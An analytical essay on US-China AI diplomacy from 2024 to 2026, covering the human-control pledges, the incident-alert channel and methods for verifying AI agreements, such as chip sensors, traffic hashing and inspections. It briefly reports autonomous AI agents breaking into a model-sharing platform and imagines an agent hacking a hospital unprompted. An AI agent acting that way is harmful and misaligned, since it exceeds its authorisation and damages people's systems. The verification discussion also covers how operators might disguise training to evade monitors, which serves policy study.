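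The talks led to a more specific statement on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. According to ChinaTalk, the two sides had used a working group on nuclear command and control that year. They therefore negotiated in private and published the result, roughly as governments have done with most agreements since Wilson's time.

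The promise required little of either side. The United States had already said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that a human would remain "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and few leaders would want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. Beijing had been less explicit, so the statement did add something. Like other promises of human control, it is very hard for outsiders to check. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the official talks modest, and the governments did not hold another round for more than two years.

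### How the dialogue resumed

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that it was hard to agree on them while the two countries were competing. Bessent was more definite on CNBC, describing plans for a protocol on best practices that would keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists or criminals. On 19 May, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue.

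The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* treated the Chinese announcement as confirmation of what Bessent had said. He had described an agreement on television, and Beijing confirmed it within days. This precedent is useful for judging what happened in November.

The months before the next summit did little to build trust. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators attributed American interest in talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that on 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale "distillation", which means training one's own model on the output of a rival's. China called the accusation groundless. In July, autonomous OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face,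 a platform for sharing AI models, which gave both governments a concrete example of the kind of accident they might need to explain to each other.

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry said that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only within that framework, because the two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva two years earlier.

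The National Security Council and the State Department led the US side in 2024, while the main negotiators in 2026 were economic officials. The change may help the two sides reach agreement, because they can trade concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs or farm goods. Trager's models suggest that discussing several issues together also makes private statements more informative. But a treasury secretary does not command the armed forces, and a government angry about tariffs could suspend the AI talks in retaliation.

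### Comparing the September texts

Each government published its own account of the Washington summit on 26 September. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the relevant passage of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version in English.

| Point | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "artificial intelligence (AI)" |
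| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The countries "agreed to establish" it |
| Next meeting | An "exchange" that will occur "by November 2026" | A "round" to be held "in November" |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI-related incidents" |

The most noticeable difference, the name for the technology, is probably the least important. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and the White House said that Xi had agreed to use the new term. Beijing still wrote "artificial intelligence" in September and November. Either Xi did not agree, or he agreed to something narrower than the White House described, such as the Americans using the new term themselves.

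The two passages otherwise match closely enough to suggest that officials negotiated them together. Both describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and both put the incident channel in a separate sentence. So the governments probably had the same technology in mind. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. If an ordinary AI model caused an accident, an official who did not want to report it could point out that the model was not superintelligent. North Korea used a similar distinction between "missile" and "satellite" to get around the Leap Day understanding.

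The timing matters more because it is one of the few things in either text that a government could clearly fail to meet. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American "by November" but not Beijing's "in November". A meeting on 28 November would have satisfied Beijing's wording, but a strict reader of the American text could call it late. "Exchange" is also looser than "round", which suggests that delegations will meet specifically to discuss AI. Yonhap thought "exchange" might refer to the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, in which case an hour's conversation that touched on AI would be enough.

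Both governments also reported progress on military crisis communications. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes China's one-page statement as "light on details", though the statement said the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. The incident channel had no comparable document. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

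### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

The two leaders met again for about an hour on 19 November. According to the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the leaders, though it does say that the two sides agreed to map out an action plan for their relationship. It does not mention military decisions, the AI dialogue or the incident channel.

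The White House does not appear to have published a readout of its own. Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted at least minimum guardrails on AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he spoke against strong regulation of AI.

Bessent gave a much more specific account on CNBC the next day. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements but described its scope in three ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should be launched without human involvement.

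These would be very different promises. If humans must take part in any military decision, neither country could use a ship's automatic defences, which may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. If the promise covers only the launch of major operations, a drone could choose its own targets once a person had launched the operation. The word "involved" is also weak, because it covers an officer who approves a computer's list of 200 targets in five minutes and may not have made a meaningful decision about any of them.

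Beijing appears to have neither confirmed nor contradicted Bessent's account. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with that account, but also with there being no military agreement at all. The leaders did not include the promise in the declaration they published with Vladimir Putin the same day. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists the declaration's main subjects as UN reform, fuel, international courts and nuclear war. AI is not among them, though the leaders may have left it out because Russia was not part of the AI talks.

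Beijing's silence has several possible explanations. Chinese readouts usually concentrate on what Xi said, and Beijing may confirm the agreement later, as it confirmed the dialogue in May. Bessent may have presented Xi's agreement to a general principle as a firmer promise to make the trip look more successful. Or Xi may have accepted the promise privately because China's armed forces would object to a public one. China had already declined to sign an American-written declaration on the responsible military use of AI, as China-US Focus noted in 2024, but it may have objected to the American authorship as much as to the contents.

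The second explanation seems somewhat more likely than the third, because nobody trying to protect a secret concession would want Bessent to describe it on television. Under either explanation, American critics could quote Bessent if the Pentagon broke the promise, but Beijing could say it had never made one. The Lima statement covered far less, yet neither government can easily disown it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that more than a week after the Shenzhen meeting, neither side had explained how the wider understanding would work.

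### Did the November dialogue meet?

Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of decisions. A week later, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the talks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

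By early December, there seemed to be no public report that delegations had met. They may have met quietly, the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, or they may have missed the date. Governments often miss such dates, and a short delay would be little evidence of their intentions. But outsiders still cannot tell whether the two governments kept their promise to meet, which is about the easiest promise in this episode to check.

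### An alert channel without published rules

Less is public about the incident channel than about the dialogue. Neither government has published a threshold for reporting an incident, named the office that would send or receive an alert, or described what either side must do after one. It is unclear whether the channel is working yet, since both September texts recorded only an agreement to establish it.

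Suppose an AI agent run by an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers without being told to. The company would probably notice before the government did, and would need to know whom to tell. An American official would then have to decide whether a break-in at one hospital was serious enough to alert China. The Chinese official who received the alert might want to know whether the agent was still active and how to stop it, but the company might consider that information a trade secret. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies were a key element missing from the plan.

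A vague threshold can also make a crisis worse. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. If Beijing expected an alert about every escaped agent and Washington planned to report only the worst cases, Beijing would see Washington's silence about the hospital as a sign of guilt.

Governments have solved similar problems before. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, they agreed on a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents if the radioactive release could cross a border, and specifies what information to include. China and the United States both joined it. The equivalent trigger for AI might be a system gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. This would be narrower than "incidents" but much easier to apply.

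A channel also works only if the other side answers. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful about the new channel. He told Lim and Kok that it requires only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust.

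Sun is probably right about incidents that the other side would discover anyway. A government has good reason to warn of these incidents, because it may then avoid being blamed for a deliberate attack. It has much less reason to report a dangerous failure inside its own laboratory, since it would be admitting fault and might reveal how capable the model was. The channel could work well for accidents that cross the border but miss the early warnings that safety researchers most want governments to share.

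### Should the two governments sign anything?

The R Street Institute thinks the United States and China should keep talking but sign nothing, because a useful dialogue can drift into binding limits that hurt whichever side honours them. It prefers something like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which helped leaders communicate without restricting their weapons. But the two governments set up that hotline by signing a memorandum in June 1963. Its annex specified the circuits and equipment, and it did not commit either side to disarm. R Street's fear of one-sided limits is reasonable, but it is a reason to be careful about what to sign, not to avoid signing anything. A written list of reportable incidents, for example, would not limit what anybody builds.

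MacCarthy and Schonander also want to avoid arms-control bargaining, but they propose a more active programme in which technical experts from both countries exchange information about urgent risks without negotiating over it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, suggests starting with how to test models for extreme dangers. Tests in both countries are immature and mostly unstandardised, and models keep changing after release. The two sides could compare, for instance, how they organise red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave.

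Ignorance of a model's dangers is only part of the problem. A government may know how dangerous its model is and release it anyway because a rival is about to release a similar one. Information about tests can also help the other side's developers, and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal has warned that a dialogue would probably lead to the theft of intellectual property, according to Semafor. Supporters can reply that experts could discuss test methods without handing over models or results, and that governments could not write sensible limits without reliable tests. Technical exchange is therefore a good place to start, though it would do little by itself to slow a race.

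Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is associated with the case for negotiated constraints. The basic argument is that exchanging advice is not enough, because neither government will accept a serious disadvantage unless the other does too. ChinaTalk describes an ambitious version called Plan A, in which the two countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. China has an obvious reason to refuse, because it is behind and a pause could keep it there. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, writes about Chinese fears that safety talks will become a tool of containment. There is also no established way to check that a country has paused training. The best answer is to start with a limit that does not preserve either country's lead, such as a ban on releasing models that help users make biological weapons.

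Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment is associated with a different approach, in which each country takes safety measures in parallel without waiting for a deal. Like the nuclear withdrawals of 1991, this approach suits precautions each government wants for its own sake, and it does not require them to agree on wording. But either side can stop when a precaution becomes burdensome, and the other may not know. Parallel measures are therefore more promising for testing models and guarding them against theft than for giving up a military advantage. They could still make later negotiations easier, because each government would have domestic rules the other could read.

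### How much should they disclose?

Other critics object mainly to how little the governments reveal about what they agree to. Companies cannot report incidents to the right office if they don't know the threshold, and legislators cannot object to a promise whose terms change from one interview to the next. It was unclear in September which incidents would justify using the channel, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and it was still unclear two months later.

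If officials put the incident channel's rules in writing, the American reporting law might require the State Department to send them to Congress. As a spoken political commitment, the Shenzhen understanding could fall outside that law. It could also fall outside the law if the Pentagon later arranged the details.

The strongest argument against disclosure is that it could discourage warnings. A government that expects every alert to appear in the news will send fewer, and officials could learn from a precise public threshold how serious an incident can be before they have to report it. These are reasons to keep individual alerts and perhaps some technical details confidential, but the governments could still publish who runs the channel, how quickly the other side must reply, and roughly what sort of incident it covers. They could also publish the number of test messages each year to show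 that someone answers, without revealing any real emergency.

### Agreement without evidence of compliance

China and the United States trust each other very little, but they have reached several agreements by talking privately and publishing short texts afterwards. This is some evidence that private talks can work between them, as they did between Cold War enemies. The two governments never tried to negotiate in public, so it doesn't show that openness would have failed. They also agreed mostly on things that required few concessions. The United States tightened controls on advanced AI chips without China's consent three days before the Shenzhen summit, and neither government has accepted a limit on how capable its models may become.

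The talks have so far produced almost no evidence about compliance. Nobody outside the two governments can examine how they would decide to use nuclear weapons, and the Shenzhen understanding has no agreed public wording to judge their conduct against. The incident channel may eventually provide a better test. If an American AI system damages a Chinese network and journalists find out, they can ask both governments whether Washington sent a warning and how quickly. Either government could decline to answer, but if both gave the same date and time, outsiders would have their first real sign that one of these promises had changed what officials did.

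## Checking compliance without revealing too much

China and the United States could check each other's AI promises much better by letting inspectors into their data centres. But the inspectors might also learn how quickly the other side could turn its computing power to military use. Monitoring close enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets that weaken the monitored state, a problem known as the transparency-security tradeoff. Close monitoring also makes an agreement harder to keep secret, because many people have to help with the monitoring.

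### Why states refuse inspections

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom reach arms control agreements because they refuse inspections that would reveal more than the banned weapons. Arms races are expensive, so rivals should usually prefer an agreement that leaves them equally secure for less money. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why they seldom reach one, because a state could remove that fear by allowing inspections.

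Coe and Vaynman model one state that could arm and another that monitors it, though they show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both can arm. Arming costs money and may fail, but a state that succeeds can demand a larger share of whatever the two are disputing. The monitoring state may respond by building its own weapons, imposing sanctions or attacking, each of which hurts both states. A deal avoids these losses, and the monitoring state can use part of what it saves to reward the other for not arming.

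Monitoring must be good enough that the inspected state would rather keep its reward than arm and risk being caught. It must also reveal little enough that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible, even though both states would gain from one.

Coe and Vaynman call a deal "closed" if each side relies on its own spies and satellites, and "open" if the monitored state cooperates, for example by admitting inspectors. The terms describe only how the deal is monitored, so governments can publish a closed deal in full.

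### A numerical example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states share 10 units of value a year and count each year as worth 90 percent of the one before. Everything they will ever share is then worth 100 units today. A conflict would leave the monitoring state with 50 and the other state with 30, and waste 20. The other state can give up 1 unit a year to try to arm secretly, with a 20 percent chance of success each year. Success would raise its expected value to 80.

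Spies and satellites alone catch a failed attempt 10 percent of the time. If the deal is worth *V* to the state that could arm, that state complies only if

0.9*V* ≥ −1 + 0.9 × [0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × (0.1 × 30 + 0.9*V*)].

The left side is the value of continuing to comply. The right side is the value of cheating, which combines the cost of arming, the chance of success and, if the attempt fails, the chances of being caught or of keeping the deal. The smallest *V* that satisfies the condition is about 62. The monitoring state will not accept less than the 50 it could get from conflict. Together the two states need about 112, but only 100 is available.

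Inspections improve detection, but what the inspectors learn would also help the monitoring state in a conflict. Under the table's assumptions, this knowledge moves some value from the inspected state to the monitoring state if they fight.

| Monitoring | Chance of catching a failed attempt | Value moved in a conflict | Monitoring state needs | Other state needs | Total | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
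| Spies and satellites only | 10% | 0 | 50 | 62 | 112 | No |
| Light inspections | 20% | 2 | 52 | 54 | 106 | No |
| Moderate inspections | 50% | 5 | 55 | 41 | 96 | Yes |
| Near-total access | 90% | 15 | 65 | 39 | 104 | No |
| Moderate inspections of a site full of military secrets | 50% | 20 | 70 | 39 | 109 | No |

Better detection makes cheating less attractive, so the inspected state needs a smaller reward. The reward can't fall below about 39, however, because the state could always expel the inspectors and arm openly. At an ordinary site, moderate inspections make a deal possible, but lighter or much heavier ones do not. At the site full of secrets, no level of inspection would make a deal possible if exposure rose in proportion to the improvement in detection.

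### Warships, missiles and Saddam's palaces

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report on it. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, which were much harder to tell apart from civilian industry and the civilian population. Inspectors could have helped, but Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were.

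Iraqi president Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors in the 1990s, and American officials concluded he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that he was mostly protecting himself. The inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that ran his bodyguards, while the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. A government that keeps inspectors out of an AI laboratory may likewise be hiding a violation or only protecting other secrets, and an outsider may not be able to tell which.

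The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how better-designed inspections can check compliance while revealing less. The United States first proposed letting inspectors go almost anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The negotiators later agreed on narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

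Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in the settings they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. They chose these settings themselves, so their evidence shows that the tradeoff between checking compliance and revealing too much has blocked important agreements, but not how often it is the main obstacle.

### Giving secret evidence to an international body

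A government that learns of a violation through its own intelligence may be unable to prove it publicly without exposing a spy or revealing what its satellites can detect. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that governments often want to reveal other states' violations but stay silent to protect their sources. An international body can help if it can receive, analyse and act on the evidence without sharing it more widely.

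Carnegie and Carson use the example of the IAEA. They found that governments shared more intelligence once the agency became better at protecting it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing is more certain, because nobody can count facilities that are still hidden.

This solution gives governments with good intelligence influence over the inspectors, because those governments choose what to pass on. If most of the evidence about AI came from the United States, China would have reason to doubt the inspectors' verdicts. Acton (2014) concludes in *International Verification and Intelligence* that sharing intelligence is risky for both intelligence agencies and inspectorates but critical to effective verification. An international body must also know what the parties promised before it can judge whether they complied, so two governments could not use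 one to check a secret agreement without disclosing the terms to it.

### Six layers of AI verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed plan for checking rules on large AI projects, which it defines as projects using thousands of advanced chips for months. Inspectors must confirm four things: that a state describes its declared AI work accurately, that this work follows the rules, that known data centres are used for nothing else, and that no large data centres are hidden. A state that wants to cheat will pick the weakest point, so perfect monitoring of declared data centres achieves little if the state can easily build a secret one.

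Baker and colleagues describe six sets of methods, or layers, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

| Layer | What it observes | What is still missing | Who would have to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code and data that a chip uses | Chip designs that both sides trust | Chip designers, data centre operators |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Suitable taps, and software to compare traffic with declared work | Operators, installers, analysts |
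| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements | Tamper-proof equipment, and reliable ways to interpret the readings | Operators, installers, analysts |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees report | Little technology, but protection for employees | Many employees |
| Interviews | What employees reveal, sometimes by mistake | Little technology, but better evidence that interviews work | Many employees |
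| National intelligence | Whatever spies, hackers and intercepted messages reveal | Better evidence of how much it would catch | A few officials |

In principle, security features inside the chips would reveal the most, but today's chips are probably not secure enough. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Manufacturers cannot repair some flaws after a chip is made, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million advanced chips would cost about $120 billion. Taps and sensors would avoid some of this expense because technicians could attach them to existing equipment.

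Much of the plan relies on confidentiality-preserving verification, which means checking compliance while revealing as little else as possible to the inspectors. One method uses a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides guard. The inspected state brings in its model and training records, and the inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of the work to see whether the results match. The inspectors supply the computers to guard against faked results. To guard against theft, the inspected state controls everything that leaves the room, so the inspectors might take away only a verdict.

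The layers that rely on people are closest to ready. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Somebody in a group that large might expose a violation, but a government that intends to cheat can choose a smaller, more loyal team. That team could shrink further as AI systems take over more of the programming.

### A cheat with billions to spend

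*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that states trying to cheat would have physical control of their own chips and might spend billions of dollars to defeat the monitoring. Safeguards that stop a company from cheating to save a little money may not stop a government that thinks its survival is at stake. Verification should therefore aim to make cheating vastly more difficult, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long.

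They organise the possible checks around three aims:

- To find the chips, inspectors could count them and keep a registry of their owners and locations, or the chips could report their own positions.
- To check that known chips are not doing forbidden training, inspectors could re-run samples of declared work, attach monitoring processors, or limit the connections between groups of chips.
- To check that safety tests are genuine, both sides could run the tests in secure hardware that hides the model from the examiner.

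Whistleblowers and interviews could support all of these.

Limiting connections between chips is attractive because it reveals little. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. They might allow fast connections within a group of 128 chips but only slow ones to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, but it could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in training a large model.

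Scher and Thiergart expected most of these methods to need years of development, but noted that physical access can often replace missing technology. A government could admit inspectors now, whereas secure location reporting was at least two years away when they wrote. However, physical access also exposes the most secrets, so better technology matters mainly because it would let governments accept checks they would otherwise refuse.

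### What engineers had tested by the end of 2026

Researchers have demonstrated parts of this plan on a small scale. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around a power cable supplying one advanced AI chip. Software learned the chip's pattern of electric current during permitted work, then raised an alarm when the current differed from that pattern. Kimpson hid short bursts of training among ordinary use, in which a finished model answers questions. The monitor caught all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

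This is a very good result, but even this low rate of false alarms would produce about 1,100 an hour if it held across a data centre with 10,000 separately monitored chips. The test also used a tiny model and did not include an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to fool the monitor.

The monitor is only as reliable as its recording of permitted work. If inspectors leave out some permitted activity, constant false alarms will reveal the mistake. But if an operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may classify training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely, which requires the kind of access that sensors are supposed to reduce.

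Kimpson describes two other tests from 2026, in which researchers used examples to teach software to recognise training. In ordinary conditions, the software was right 97 percent of the time in one test and 98 percent in the other. Detection fell to between 43 and 88 percent against some disguises the software had not seen before, although one team recovered nearly all of the loss with a second check.

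Other methods are further from use:

| Method | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Current sensor | Detect hidden training | Tested on one chip |
| Lightweight proof of a model's output | Show that a particular model produced an answer | Tested, but reveals some information about the model |
| Secure gateway | Record a data centre's traffic without revealing it | Design only |
| Joint approval of training | Prevent a large training run from starting until all parties sign | No prototype |

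The second row comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the last from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would convert all traffic entering or leaving a data centre into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the underlying data but do not reveal it. Inspectors would keep the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and ask the operator to bring the matching data to a secure facility. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one misreported record. The gateway would make it hard to send the results of forbidden work out of the building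 unnoticed, but it would not stop the work itself. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

### How much doubt is acceptable?

Even good instruments leave some doubt, and governments have to decide how much they can accept. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspectors.

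Daley warns that better AI could make this problem worse. Software that uses power records to detect forbidden training may also infer from them when a laboratory is running its experiments. The laboratory's government then has a reason to hand over less data, which leaves more doubt and gives opponents of the agreement a reason to demand closer inspections. Stored records add to the danger because nobody knows what future systems could infer from them. Daley therefore wants the inspected side to be able to check what inspectors collect, keep and pass on. Researchers have measured and reduced this kind of leakage in six limited tasks, but it is still conjecture whether the protection would hold against a hostile government.

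### When secrecy gets in the way of checking

Two governments can keep an entire agreement secret and still check compliance with the spies and satellites they would have used anyway. An analyst can count the cooling units at a data centre without knowing that an agreement prompted the request. An agreement can therefore be both deniable and verifiable when national intelligence is enough to check it, as it was for the missiles in Turkey.

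Keeping an agreement secret conflicts with checking compliance when the checks need the other side's help. Foreign inspectors need visas, escorts and written rules about where they may go. A chip registry needs information from every large owner, and company engineers have to explain their records before anyone can re-run a training job. These people could reveal the agreement, and the paperwork would help prove it exists.

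An agreement is much harder to keep secret when more people know about it. Suppose that each person who knows has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. A secret shared by 20 people has about a 90 percent chance of lasting five years, but one shared by 1,000 people has less than a 1 percent chance. Whistleblower programmes are the worst fit for a secret agreement because they depend on employees speaking up, which would reveal it.

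A government could instead pass a domestic law and present it as its own decision, as the Netherlands and Japan did with their export rules. Its officials could then check compliance without knowing about the promise to a foreign partner. But the partner would have to trust their reports, and sending foreign inspectors would make it much harder to believe that the law was the government's own decision.

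If the governments admit to an agreement but keep its terms secret, inspectors can visit openly. But companies cannot stay below a training limit nobody has told them about, and employees cannot report a breach they do not recognise. Engineers also need to know what to check. Amodo, which builds verification tools, notes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that some tools can test only one specific claim, so it needs governments to say which claims matter most.

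Keeping only the inspection data secret causes far fewer problems. Everyone can know the limit and who checks it, while power records and model files stay confidential. The public would still have to trust the inspectors' verdict, but employees and journalists would know what counts as a breach.

| Promise | If the agreement's existence is secret | If only its terms are secret | If only the inspection data are secret |
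|---|---|---|---|
| Warn of AI incidents | Partner can check only incidents it discovers itself | Little better, unless companies learn what they must report | Inspectors could compare company records with the warnings sent |
| Test models before release | Partner sees the release but must trust a private report | Partner's experts could watch, but company staff would learn much of the terms | Both sides could run agreed tests on a trusted cluster |
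| Keep humans in control of weapons | Partner depends almost entirely on spies | Little better | Still very hard, because checks could expose command systems |
| Limit training | Partner may spot a very large hidden data centre | Inspectors could count chips, but operators must know the limit | Best prospects, once the tools are ready |

The tradeoff between checking compliance and revealing too much is severe for the promise about weapons. Baker and colleagues' methods would not help much, because they are designed for projects that use thousands of chips, and a narrow military system may need very few.

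Secrecy also limits what a government can do after it detects a breach. If Washington learned from a spy that Beijing had broken a secret training limit, complaining publicly could expose both the spy and the agreement. Washington could still retaliate privately or stop following the limit itself. If the agreement were public, Washington could also give the evidence in confidence to an international body, which could announce a finding without revealing the source.

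### Is AI too easy to hide?

Critics object that AI is software, which people can copy in minutes and run almost anywhere. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts AI with two Soviet missiles, one banned and one allowed, that had identical first stages. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, but the article argues that AI has no comparable physical signal.

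The usual reply is that the chips needed to train an advanced model are much harder to hide than code. Kimpson's sensor also shows that training can have a physical signal. But the signal only distinguishes training from other work, so inspectors would still need to test the resulting model to find out whether it is dangerous.

Finding hidden chips is harder than monitoring known ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They attribute about 1.1 million of the rest to China, without naming the owners, and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller ones. New chips are easier to track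 because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

The objection becomes stronger as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, because a violation that once needed a huge data centre might then fit into an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of a monitoring system. Baker and colleagues accept that no limit on computing power can hold forever, and see verification partly as a way to gain time to prepare defences. This is a good reply for an agreement meant to last several years, but not for a permanent one. The objection is also correct about finished models, because counting chips will not reveal that someone has copied a dangerous model onto a drive.

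Governments could also try to restrict research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with such a rule, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready, and others may prove undesirable. Many would depend on researchers knowing what they were forbidden to study, so a limit on research would be even harder to keep secret than a limit on chips.
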